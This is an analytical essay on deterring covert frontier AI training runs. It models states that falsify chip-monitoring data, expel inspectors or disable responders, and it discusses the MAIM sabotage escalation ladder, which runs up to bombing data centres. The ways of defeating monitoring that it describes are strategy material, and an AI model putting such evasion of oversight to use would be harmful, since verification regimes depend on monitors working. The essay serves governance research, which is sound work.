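# Deterring covert frontier AI training when the violator can strike the monitors first

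## Secret training runs, monitoring and deterrence

Deterring a state means persuading it in advance that an act will do it more harm than good. Governments have relied on deterrence for decades to protect borders and to hold one another to arms agreements. Researchers in AI governance now ask whether it could also hold states to a limit on training the most capable AI models. No such limit exists yet. If one did, a state could break it with a covert training run, in which it trains a model above the limit and hides the work from the other parties.

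In a hypothetical case, two rival states, A and B, agree not to train any model above a certain size. Each admits the other's inspectors to its large data centres and warns that it will respond to any violation. State A then installs tens of thousands of unregistered chips in a military compound and starts a six-month training run. In the fifth month, B's analysts begin to ask why the compound draws so much power. Before they find out, A corrupts the readings from B's monitoring devices, expels B's inspectors over an alleged spying case and cripples the networks B would use to order a response. By the time B can monitor A and respond again, A has its model. If A was confident from the start that this would work, B's warning gave it little reason to keep the agreement.

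### What a frontier training run needs

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights while processing enormous amounts of data. Using the finished model is called inference. A frontier training run produces a model at or near the best that anyone can build.

Developers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes:

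training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × time

Analysts commonly measure computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 chip. One H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the precision usual in training. If 100,000 of them run for 90 days at 40% of that speed, they perform roughly 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 draw up to about 70 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. These round figures fit the range in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), in which training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 processors and running one takes only a few.

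A hidden run has to use fewer chips, so it takes longer. By the formula, cutting the chips from 100,000 to 10,000 stretches the same run to 900 days. Better training methods would shorten that time. The estimates Barnett collects range from a threefold to a sixtyfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of ability, so one year of progress would cut the 900 days to somewhere between 15 and 300. That range is too wide to say with much confidence how many hidden chips an agreement could tolerate.

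The need for so much hardware also makes a limit conceivable. A handful of factories produce nearly all high-end AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, so inspectors would know which sites to inspect first.

### Why states might cap training, and why one might cheat

The case for a cap rests on what the next models might do. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list four dangers: humans losing control of AI systems, malicious use such as making biological weapons, war between great powers, and a lasting authoritarian order. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to build the means to halt frontier development. They think extinction is likely on the present course, a view many governments and experts do not share. But a state could want a cap for narrower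 reasons, such as fear that a rival will get a decisive military advantage first.

Under Barnett's version of a cap, states prohibit training above a compute threshold. Except for small groups of chips, they gather all AI chips into monitored data centres. They track new chips from the factory and install hardware that can distinguish training from inference. They also restrict research that would let people train dangerous models with less compute. Each state lets the others check that it has complied, and ordinary use of existing models continues.

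Although the harm comes from using a model, there are two reasons to restrict training. Training needs far more chips than use does, and nobody knows how to prove that a model has been deleted. The weights of the largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on one disk, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. Even a state that had honestly deleted every copy might be unable to convince its rivals. This affects the timing of any threatened penalty, because the response window (the time between the start of a covert run and the point after which no response can undo its advantage) probably closes at about the moment training ends. After that, a responder would have to find every small cluster that could run the model.

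While the other parties comply with a cap, even a modest advance from a hidden run would put the violator ahead. If the new model can do AI research, it may help improve its successors through inference alone, without a second giant training run that others could detect. A state that believes its rival is cheating also has a defensive reason to cheat. Barnett warns that governments might stockpile chips before a cap takes effect and may not be willing to let others track the chips in their military data centres. A violator might therefore start with many of the chips it needs already hidden.

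### How a threat deters

Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial, as the political scientist Glenn Snyder did around 1960 with nuclear weapons in mind. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to retaliate after the act, for example with trade sanctions or an attack on something the violator values. Deterrence by denial means convincing the violator that the act will fail because someone will notice the chips or cut the power before the run is finished. For AI training the two overlap, because wrecking a data centre halfway through a run stops the run and also punishes the violator by destroying expensive hardware.

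With either method, the threat has to meet three conditions:

- **Capability.** The responder must be able to do what it threatens. Against a covert run this includes finding the run, since nobody can hit a building they do not know about.
- **Will.** The violator must expect the responder to go through with it. If carrying out the threat would leave the responder worse off than doing nothing, the violator has good reason to doubt it. (Game theorists test for this with "subgame perfection", which asks whether each threat would still be worth carrying out when its moment came.)
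- **Cost.** The penalty must outweigh the expected gain, after allowing for the chance of never being caught.

Barnett considers whether leaders would be willing to enforce an agreement with military force, which might be necessary in extreme cases. He argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI programmes would probably be worried enough to enforce the rule on others. This is plausible, but it assumes that the responder still has the information and forces to act.

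A violator that moves first can attack the monitors. Nuclear planners faced the same problem in the 1950s, when a surprise attack on a limited number of air bases might have destroyed much of the American bomber fleet. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued that an enemy is deterred by the forces that would survive its attack, however large the force was beforehand. A state has second-strike capability if its forces can survive an attack and retaliate. Missile submarines are the standard example because they are hard to find.

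The same idea applies to AI agreements as surviving capacity, *s*, which is the share of the responder's ability to respond that remains after a first strike. It ranges from 1, when the strike has not reduced that ability, to 0, when the violator can ignore the threatened penalty, however severe.

Monitors are harder to protect than submarines because, under a plan like Barnett's, the devices that check what the chips are doing sit in data centres on the violator's own territory. Inspectors also work there only with the violator's permission. Barnett writes that the hardware has not advanced beyond prototypes and demonstrations, and that it would have to withstand attack by a state. Barnett and Scher also worry that if countries restrain each other by threatening sabotage, the arrangement is stable only while each has good visibility into the other's AI projects. A state that can block its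 rival's visibility can end that stability whenever it chooses.

### Violator, monitor and responder

The violator is the state that breaks the limit on training. The monitor is whoever watches for violations, whether an international inspectorate, a rival's intelligence service or the engineers who read the data from monitored chips. The responder is whoever would impose the penalty. One state may be both monitor and responder. If the roles are separate, the violator needs to stop only one of them from doing its job, because a responder that no longer hears from its monitors has little to act on, and monitors can't impose the penalty themselves if the responder is paralysed.

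A first strike on monitoring is any attack or obstruction that disables monitors or responders before they can act. The term is broader here than in nuclear strategy, and many of the acts it covers involve no explosion.

One way to strike first is to blind the monitors. The violator might falsify the readings from chips, jam or destroy satellites, or cut the links that carry the data abroad. Quietly falsifying data serves it better than destroying equipment, because a sudden loss of signal is itself a warning. The other side could announce beforehand that it will treat any loss of signal as a violation, but when a signal was lost, it would have to decide whether to risk a conflict over what might be a broken cable.

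A violator can also disable the responders by attacking their forces, their command networks or the cyber tools they planned to use to stop the run. This is the most dangerous course because, between the United States and China, it would be an act of war against a nuclear-armed state, which would be very unlikely to ignore it.

Obstructing monitors by legal or political means is easier than attacking them. A state can turn inspectors away on grounds of military secrecy, stall a vote in the body that supervises the agreement, or withdraw altogether. The other parties are then left arguing over whether anyone has broken a rule. Russia set a precedent in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when it announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency (War on the Rocks, 2026).

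### The diplomacy of late 2026

Governments have begun to discuss AI risk, but the talks are still far from a cap on training. The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The next round was scheduled for November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). American documents call the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

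The essay in War on the Rocks classes both steps as confidence-building measures, voluntary arrangements that make rivals more transparent to each other. They include no verification or enforcement, and they leave both countries free to train what they like. The incident channel is also unlikely to reveal a covert run. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that a typical notice would concern an AI agent that had broken into computers in the other country, and that each government would first have to make its own companies report such events. If the covert run were a state programme, the government responsible for sending the notice would also be hiding the run.

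The channel might still help with false alarms. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that an intrusion by stray AI agents was not a deliberate attack. The same doubt would arise if monitoring equipment failed when tensions were high. A working channel could keep the failure from being mistaken for a first strike, although a violator that had attacked the monitors could also use it to claim the damage was accidental.

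Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two sides had also scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. Bessent expressed modest hopes for the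 November talks, saying he wanted the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

On 9 November France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed by several governments and by companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms for their models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text has no means of enforcement. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions.

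UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states in Barbados on 23 November to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he called in the Security Council for common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", in the words of Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His call is so far only a request, and verifying how risky a known model is differs from verifying that nobody is training an unknown one.

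None of these arrangements contains a training cap with verification and penalties, and the prospects for one look poor. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and Trump has said that he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. Barnett agrees that leaders would probably refuse intrusive inspections today, but he points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union opened nuclear sites to each other despite deep distrust. The comparison is limited because both sides in START knew roughly what a warhead could do, whereas War on the Rocks cites uncertainty about AI's military value as one reason to expect great powers to reject constraints. Still, leaders who came to see a cap as necessary would need to know whether they could enforce it.

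### The positions in dispute

People who have worked on enforcement disagree about which approach to take. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. A second proposal is a monitored agreement backed by a limited response. Under a third, Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD), each side would keep the means to destroy or switch off the other's AI data centres at short notice. Sceptics of all three would rely less on threats. The dispute is over whether monitors and responders would survive a first strike, whether anyone would find a covert run in time, and whether a state would really carry out a proportionate response, one limited by the injury it has suffered and by what it takes to end the violation.

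## The game when the violator can move first

A state considering a covert training run has to predict what the responder will do months later, when the run may have been discovered and the responder may be under attack. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a method for this called backward induction. The analyst works out what a player would do at the last possible decision and, given that answer, does the same for each earlier decision in turn. For a training cap, this separates the threats a violator should take seriously from those it can ignore, and a first strike can move a threat from the first group to the second.

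### Threats nobody would carry out

In a small example that leaves out monitoring, one state can keep to the cap or break it. If it breaks the cap, a second state can retaliate or do nothing. Retaliating would leave the second state slightly worse off than doing nothing. In each cell of the table, the first number is the payoff to the state that might break the cap, and the second is the payoff to the state that might retaliate.

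| | Plan: retaliate against any violation | Plan: do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the cap | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Break the cap | −10, −12 | 10, −10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. In one equilibrium of this game, one player breaks the cap and the other does nothing. In another, one player keeps to the cap and the other plans to retaliate against any violation. In that equilibrium, the player planning to retaliate loses nothing by it, because it never has to carry out the plan.

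But the second state would not carry out this plan. If the first state did break the cap, the second would get −12 by following through and −10 by doing nothing, so it would do nothing. Nash equilibrium allows such threats because it only requires players to choose well along the path that play actually takes, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explained in *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005).

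In 1965, the German economist Reinhard Selten found a way to exclude equilibria that depend on threats no one would carry out. A subgame starts at a point where the player about to move knows everything that has happened so far, and it includes everything that could follow. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those nobody expects to reach. In the example, the subgame after a violation consists of one decision, and the best choice is to do nothing. The only subgame-perfect outcome is therefore that the first state breaks the cap. Mäler's *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, which Selten shared with John Nash and John Harsanyi, called the threats that this test removes "empty".

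Selten was studying competition between a few large firms, not war, when he defined subgame perfection. He recalls in *Reinhard Selten*, his autobiographical note for the Nobel prize, that his model had many equilibria and he wanted to describe what was special about the one he found natural. He soon joined a group of game theorists working for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, where he built models of nuclear deterrence. By his account, the group made important theoretical advances but produced nothing of practical value to the agency.

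The interest in threats came from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about nuclear strategy. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) traces this influence to a 1964 paper in which Selten noted that Schelling had asked how people commit themselves to threats, a problem the game theory of the day assumed away. Myerson also explains that a table is a poor tool for studying this problem because it treats the players as choosing complete plans at the same moment, which hides timing and information. The table above does not show that the violator moves first and that the responder can then reconsider.

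Selten later found his own test too weak. His 1975 paper, *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, named the 1965 idea subgame perfection and added a stricter test, now known as trembling-hand perfection. It supposes that every player has a tiny chance of making a mistake at every decision, so every part of the game can be reached and every planned reaction has to make sense. The difference matters for covert training because a responder that loses contact with its monitoring devices may not know whether it faces an attack or a power cut. Its decision then doesn't begin a subgame, so subgame perfection doesn't separately test what the responder plans to do.

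### How a threat becomes credible

A state that warns it will fight if invaded is describing what it would do anyway, so its threat is credible without further support. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) describes a harder case, a threat to do something that the threatener would not want to do either before the event or after it. Such a threat works only if the threatener can change its incentives, or reveal them, so that the other side expects it to follow through. Schelling illustrates the difference in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France.

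A promise to enforce a training cap looks more like the promise to France. The responder stands to lose some of its position relative to a rival over some years, and its own experts may dispute how much. Leaders who would fight an invasion without calculating whether it was worthwhile might well make that calculation before acting against a data centre.

Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, sorts the ways to make such a threat more believable into reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs and manipulating risk. A general who burns the bridge behind his army reduces his freedom of action, since his troops can no longer retreat. A president who stakes the country's reputation on a response changes the payoff from backing down. Manipulating risk means starting something that could get out of hand, so the enemy must fear an outcome nobody would choose.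 Slantchev also shows that, contrary to common belief, a credible threat need not hurt the target more than it hurts the state carrying it out.

Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour, two deterrence theorists, think much of this literature is inconsistent about rationality. According to *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, the older theory treats a state as rational when others are deterring it and irrational when it threatens mutual destruction. In *Credibility and deterrence* (2009), Zagare and Kilgour object that a threat which depends on a state binding itself to an irrational act contradicts the theory's own assumptions. Under their alternative, perfect deterrence theory, a threat is credible only if it would be rational to carry it out. Zagare (2023) points out in *Double Deterrence* that anyone who assumes players are always rational has to accept that some wars cannot be avoided.

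Schelling was closer to this view than the criticism suggests. He doubted that the American government could persuade Moscow that it would really launch a general war over a small infraction, because the Soviets would expect it to think again and find a way to offer what his children called "one more chance". But he believed a state could sometimes leave itself no choice. Whether governments can really do this is an empirical question. The stricter standard seems better for designing an agreement, since a threat that meets it will also deter a violator who expects the responder to calculate coolly.

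Schelling also saw that a threat can affect the form a violation takes. If a state threatens all-out retaliation for any offence, an enemy that decides to offend anyway has a strong reason to begin with an all-out strike.

### A worked game

The following game is an original illustration. Its numbers are hypothetical, picked for easy arithmetic, and they estimate nothing about any real state.

The violator moves first. It can comply, start a covert run, or strike the monitors and responders and then start the run. Chance then determines whether the responder detects the run. If the responder detects it, it knows exactly what has happened and chooses whether to respond. Otherwise it does nothing. The violator's payoff from complying is 0.

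| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| B | Violator's gain from a run that nobody answers | 10 |
| L | Violator's loss if it suffers the full penalty | 10 |
| q | Chance of detection without a strike | 0.6 |
| q′ | Chance of detection after a strike | 0.9 |
| K | Cost of the strike to the violator | 2 |
| s | Surviving capacity after a strike | 0 to 1 |
| G | Value of the harm that a full-strength response averts | 10 |
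| C | Cost of responding | 4 |

Detection is more likely after a strike (0.9 versus 0.6) because an attack on monitors is hard to miss and suggests the attacker is hiding something.

Backward induction starts with the responder. A response at strength s averts harm worth sG and costs C, so the responder acts only if

sG ≥ C

With G = 10 and C = 4, the threat is credible only if s is at least 0.4. Without a strike, s is 1, so the response averts 10 at a cost of 4 and the threat is credible.

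Holding the cost C fixed however weak the responder has become is a substantive assumption. It fits when the main cost is the risk of a wider war, since a weak response can start a war as easily as a strong one. If the cost fell in proportion to s, a response worth making at full strength would still be worth making at any reduced strength.

Next comes the violator. If it starts a run quietly, it gains B when the responder misses the run and loses L when the responder finds it, so it expects

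(1 − q)B − qL

This is zero or less whenever

q ≥ B/(B + L)

When B and L are both 10, the responder needs at least an even chance of finding a quiet run to deter it. If that chance, q, is 0.6, the violator's expected payoff from the run is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. The violator does better by complying, so the threat deters the run.

If the violator strikes first and the response remains credible, it expects

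−K + (1 − q′)B + q′[(1 − s)B − sL]

The strike reduces the violator's payoff by K. With probability 1 − q′, the responder still misses the run and the violator keeps the whole gain B. With probability q′, the responder finds the run and responds at strength s, which cancels a share s of the gain and inflicts the same share of the loss L. The violator's expected payoff is therefore B − K − q′s(B + L), or 8 − 18s with these numbers.

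If the response is no longer credible, detection makes no difference. The violator keeps its gain, less the cost of the strike:

B − K = 8

The outcome therefore depends on how much of the responder's capacity survives.

| Surviving capacity (s) | Does the responder act on a detected run? | Violator's payoff from striking | Violator's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No: it would pay 4 to avert 3 | +8 | Strike |
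| 0.42 | Yes: it pays 4 to avert 4.2 | +0.44 | Strike |
| 0.5 | Yes: it pays 4 to avert 5 | −1 | Comply |
| 0.7 | Yes: it pays 4 to avert 7 | −4.6 | Comply |

The row for 0.42 lies in a narrow and unpleasant band. Between s = 0.40 and s = 0.444 the responder would carry out its threat, and the violator, knowing this, would strike anyway. The strike, the covert run and (nine times in ten) the response all take place. A credible response is therefore not always a sufficient one. To deter a strike, surviving capacity has to be at least as large as both of these numbers:

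C/G and (B − K)/[q′(B + L)]

C/G, here 0.40, is the point at which responding becomes worthwhile for the responder. The other expression, here 0.444, is the point at which striking stops being worthwhile for the violator.

Counterintuitively, the responder's credible threat can turn a quiet violation into a violent one. If the responder cared less about the outcome, with G at 3, it would not respond even at full strength, because it would lose 4 by responding and avert a loss of only 3. The violator would then run quietly and gain 10, with no reason to give up 2 of that to strike. With G at 10 and s at 0.3, the violator loses by running quietly and gains 8 by striking, so it strikes. This is an instance of a general finding in *Perfect deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2000) that a credible threat to respond can make an attack more likely.

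The method determines how much the violator loses by striking and how conspicuous the strike is. A violator that expels inspectors over an invented spying case may lose almost nothing. If K, the loss from striking, is 0, the responder must retain 0.556 of its capacity, up from 0.444. A violator that attacks the command networks of a nuclear power could lose far more than it hoped to gain. Once K reaches 10, no strike is worthwhile, whatever the responder would do about the training run itself.

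If the violator blinds the monitors without anyone noticing, detection becomes less likely than before the strike. If q′ falls to 0.3 while the responder's forces remain untouched (s = 1), the violator expects −2 + 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +2 and goes ahead. With these payoffs, even an undamaged responder can deter the violator only if q′ is at least 0.4.

### Larger penalties and stiffer resolve

At s = 0.3, threatening a larger penalty has no effect on a violator that strikes, because its payoff is B − K, which does not depend on the penalty L. The violator still expects 8 whether the responder announces a penalty of 10, 100 or 1,000.

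Setting L at 30 reproduces the hollow threat from the small example. If a responder with s at 0.3 carried out this threat, the violator's expected payoff would be 10 − 2 − 0.27 × 40 = −2.8. A violator that believed the threat would therefore comply, so compliance is a Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because the responder would still lose 4 by carrying out the threat to avert a loss of 3.

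A larger penalty does help if the response is already credible. Raising L from 10 to about 12.2 closes the band between 0.40 and 0.444, so the violator complies whenever it expects a response. Raising L further adds no deterrence and may make the penalty harder to impose, and therefore less credible.

The more serious objection is that an attack on monitors would make the responder more willing to act. People may have died, and a dispute over chips would have become an assault on the state. Governments have long stationed small forces abroad with this reaction in mind. Schelling describes a token force that could not escape and was too weak to win, but whose presence strengthened the commitment to full resistance. Inspectors could serve as a similar tripwire.

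In the game, stiffer resolve means a higher G, because the responder places more value on stopping the violator. Suppose G rises from 10 to 15 after the strike. At s = 0.3 the responder gains 4.5 and loses 4 by responding, so the response becomes credible, as the objection claims. But the violator still expects 8 − 18 × 0.3 = +2.6, so it strikes. The responder finds the run 90% of the time and can then respond at only 30% of its strength, so the violator expects 27% of the full penalty however high G rises.

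An automatic response has the same limit. If the responder somehow made itself unable to hold back, the violator would again expect a payoff of +2.6 at s = 0.3.

Resolve and severity together can deter a violator that neither would deter alone. With G at 15 and L at 20, the response is credible and the violator expects 8 − 0.27 × 30 = −0.1, which is just enough to deter it. An angry government might also commit forces that it had never set aside for enforcing the cap, which would raise s. So the objection has some merit if anger leads to heavier blows or brings in fresh forces, though a violator that had planned its strike well would have tried to allow for both.

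### Capacity asymmetry

So far surviving capacity has been a given number. In practice it depends on a contest between the violator's means of attack and the other side's means of withstanding attack. A simple way to represent the contest is

s = M/(M + A)

where M is protective capacity (spare sensors, hidden or hardened forces, backup networks) and A is the violator's capacity to strike. Capacity asymmetry is the ratio A/M. When the two are equal, half of the responder's capacity survives.

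Deterrence needs s to be at least 0.444, or four-ninths. Substituting this into the formula gives

A ≤ 1.25M

Deterrence fails once the violator's capacity to strike exceeds 1.25 times the responder's protective capacity, M. Between 1.25M and 1.5M, the responder still responds, but the violator goes ahead anyway. Above 1.5M, the responder does not respond.

Deterrence has little margin even when A = M. The violator then expects −1 from a strike, and would expect +1 if striking did not itself reduce its payoff. If A is 7 and M is 3, s is 0.3, and the responder would have to nearly double M, to 5.6, to bring s up to 0.444 without reducing A.

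Unprotected forces add nothing to M. Schelling illustrated Wohlstetter's point about surviving forces by noting that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10% chance of surviving one. Equal forces don't make rivals safe either, since two gunmen with identical revolvers each have a strong reason to draw first.

The ratio formula is a convenient simplification, but it can mislead because doubling both A and M leaves s unchanged. In one of Schelling's calculations, the advantage an attacker needs grows with the size of the defender's force. Suppose a defender needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. The attacker must fire just over 200 missiles at a defender with 200, more than 800 at a defender with 400, and more than 2,400 at a defender with 800. The advantage it needs therefore rises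 from parity to two to one and then three to one.

How much imbalance a monitored training cap can tolerate depends on what the responder needs. If a few dozen working sensors and one intact cyber team are enough, a large and varied system can tolerate an imbalance much greater than 1.25. But in Schelling's arithmetic, the attacker destroys missiles one at a time, whereas one piece of malicious software could disable thousands of monitoring chips if they share a design flaw. Adding more of the same chip would then give no protection.

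### What the game leaves out

Real responders do not learn exactly what has happened. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), like the game here, assumes truthful findings. Its game about an AI pause is fuller and tests whether a response is credible, but it contains no strike on the monitors. Suppose instead that the responder sees only a suspicious outage and assigns probability *p* to a covert run being the cause. If responding to an innocent outage averts nothing, the responder acts only if *p* is at least C/(sG). At full strength it needs to be 40% sure, at s = 0.7 about 57%, and at s = 0.45 about 89%. A strike therefore makes the evidence less clear and raises the probability the responder requires before acting.

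A responder that acts on weaker evidence will sometimes punish a state that has complied, which weakens deterrence. If the violator expects to suffer the full penalty by mistake 20% of the time, complying is worth −2 to it, the same as a quiet run. Any higher rate of error makes cheating the better choice. False alarms also make an unwanted conflict more likely. Schelling compared rivals in this position to two armed watchmen patrolling the same building in the dark, each tempted to shoot on sight. Both would be safer if they could agree to be a little slower to shoot.

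Uncertainty about the responder's resolve can strengthen or weaken deterrence. The game assumes the violator knows G and C exactly. If the violator can only guess at them, a threat can deter without being certain. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences showed, for a dispute over territory, that the responder needs a sufficiently high probability of following through. At s = 0.7, the violator complies if it thinks a response is at least 64% likely. Doubt hurts the responder here because the response was certain under full information.

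At s = 0.3, the violator's doubt about the responder's resolve helps deterrence, because under full information there would have been no response. Doubt also makes the very large penalty (L = 100), which would otherwise fail, effective: a 27% chance that the responder is more determined than it looks is enough to deter the strike. This is the strongest argument for a frightening threat of doubtful credibility, and it fits the companion finding by Zagare and Kilgour that threats lacking credibility can sometimes promote peace. But such a threat is a weak basis for an agreement meant to last for years. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals about powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that a state's intentions can change when new people take office or when the same people change their aims. A violator could wait for a government that it judged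 less willing to respond.

The game also ends after one round, whereas states go on dealing with each other. A responder might accept a loss this time to protect its reputation for enforcing rules. At s = 0.3, responding averts a loss of 3 but brings a loss of 4, so a reputation worth 1 would close the gap. The response would then be credible, though still too weak to stop the violator. The threat of losing future cooperation could deter it more strongly. If the violator expected to forfeit trade and other agreements worth more than 8, it would comply even if the responder had no way to hit back, because the responder can refuse to trade without missiles or cyber tools.

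On the whole, repetition helps deterrence, partly because it also lets states build credibility in small steps. Schelling suggested dividing one large threat into a series of small ones, so that the threatener can show on the first few offences that it will carry out its threats.

Repeated dealings deter cheating less if the gain from cheating once is large enough to end them. Patell and Guest note that states usually hold one another to account through such dealings, which requires that the others still have opportunities to do so. A violator that expected its hidden model to give it a decisive and lasting lead would have little reason to fear what the other parties might later withhold. Many governments doubt that AI could give anyone such a lead, and a violator that shared this doubt would have more to lose by cheating.

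Third parties can replace some of the response capacity that a strike removes. Suppose the responder is left with 0.3 of a full response, and allies beyond the violator's reach can add 0.15. If they all act as one, with the same G and C, their combined 0.45 is credible and just enough to deter, leaving the violator with a payoff of −0.1. But the allies must be willing to act, and each may prefer to leave the response to others.

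Schelling credits Arthur Lee Burns, a scholar at the Australian National University, with analysing how a mischievous third party could provoke a war between two others through an act whose author was uncertain. Similarly, a state outside the agreement, or a criminal group with good hackers, could disable the monitors and leave two governments accusing each other. A violator could also strike in a way that pointed to someone else, giving a responder unsure who had cut its cables one more reason to wait.

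## The case for threatening sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the best-known plan for stopping a rival's AI project by force. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state tries to become the only one with superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task), its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. A state that foresees this has little reason to try. The three had in mind a race with no treaty or agreed limit on training, so their plan needs some adapting to fit secret training that violates an agreed cap.

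### Why a rival would act

In September 2025, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restated the argument in reply to MAIM's critics. A state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone else, and some might let it disarm a nuclear rival. Rivals would have little reason to trust its promises not to do so, because nobody could enforce them. If the state lost control of the AI, its allies and enemies would both be in danger.

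They worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no human help. A country that entered a recursion a few months ahead of its rivals might gain a lead they could never close. The rivals would therefore want to stop the project early, while they still could.

Other analysts doubt that any state would gain so much. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, argues that AI of roughly human ability would not automatically make its owner dominant, because the owner would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. Mazarr, in the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. If they are right, a violator's rivals have less reason to stop a covert training run by force.

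Hendrycks and Khoja also think sabotage is feasible. Frontier training uses billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that a state could not easily put them underground. In 2025 they judged that most AI companies had lax security and that the chip supply chain was fragile enough for a powerful state to block for months or years. In March 2026, during a war, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Neither country has nuclear weapons, so those attacks are weak evidence of what a state would risk against a nuclear-armed one.

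### From spying to missile strikes

Under MAIM, states would respond in steps, called an escalation ladder. A rival would start with espionage, then covertly corrupt a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres. If that failed, it could bomb the data centres, and then widen hostilities to targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds some steps in between, such as hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or, near the top of the ladder, exploding a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to wreck electronics across the country below.

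The lower steps give the target a chance to back down. They also let the saboteur show its resolve with little loss to itself, like Schelling's series of small threats.

To make this safer, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to tell each other in advance which projects would provoke sabotage and how a response would escalate. They would put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and have states avoid fortifying them in ways that rivals might see as a drastic step. They also want inspections and ways to check where chips are. The simplest form of MAIM needs no treaty, though Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. Delaney adds that a government that wanted MAIM to work would avoid the highest grade of cybersecurity, so that its rivals could disrupt its projects without missiles. In *The AGI Rideout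 Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead propose making AI projects harder to disrupt.

MAIM works differently from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off it is named after. A submarine that survives an attack can retaliate a day or a month later, but a saboteur has to find the training run, judge it dangerous and disrupt it before the response window closes, which is probably when training ends.

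Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They complain that critics hold MAIM to standards meant for retaliation, such as identifying an attacker or having a secure second strike. They have a point about identification, because sabotage can stop a run even if the violator never learns who did it, but the question of a second strike is harder.

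### Red lines and what a rival can see

Much of the early criticism concerned the point at which sabotage would begin. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), checks the plan against seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. A state must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, its rivals must be able to see it cross, and everyone must know where the line is. The other four cover capability, will, consequences and whether the target considers consequences at all.

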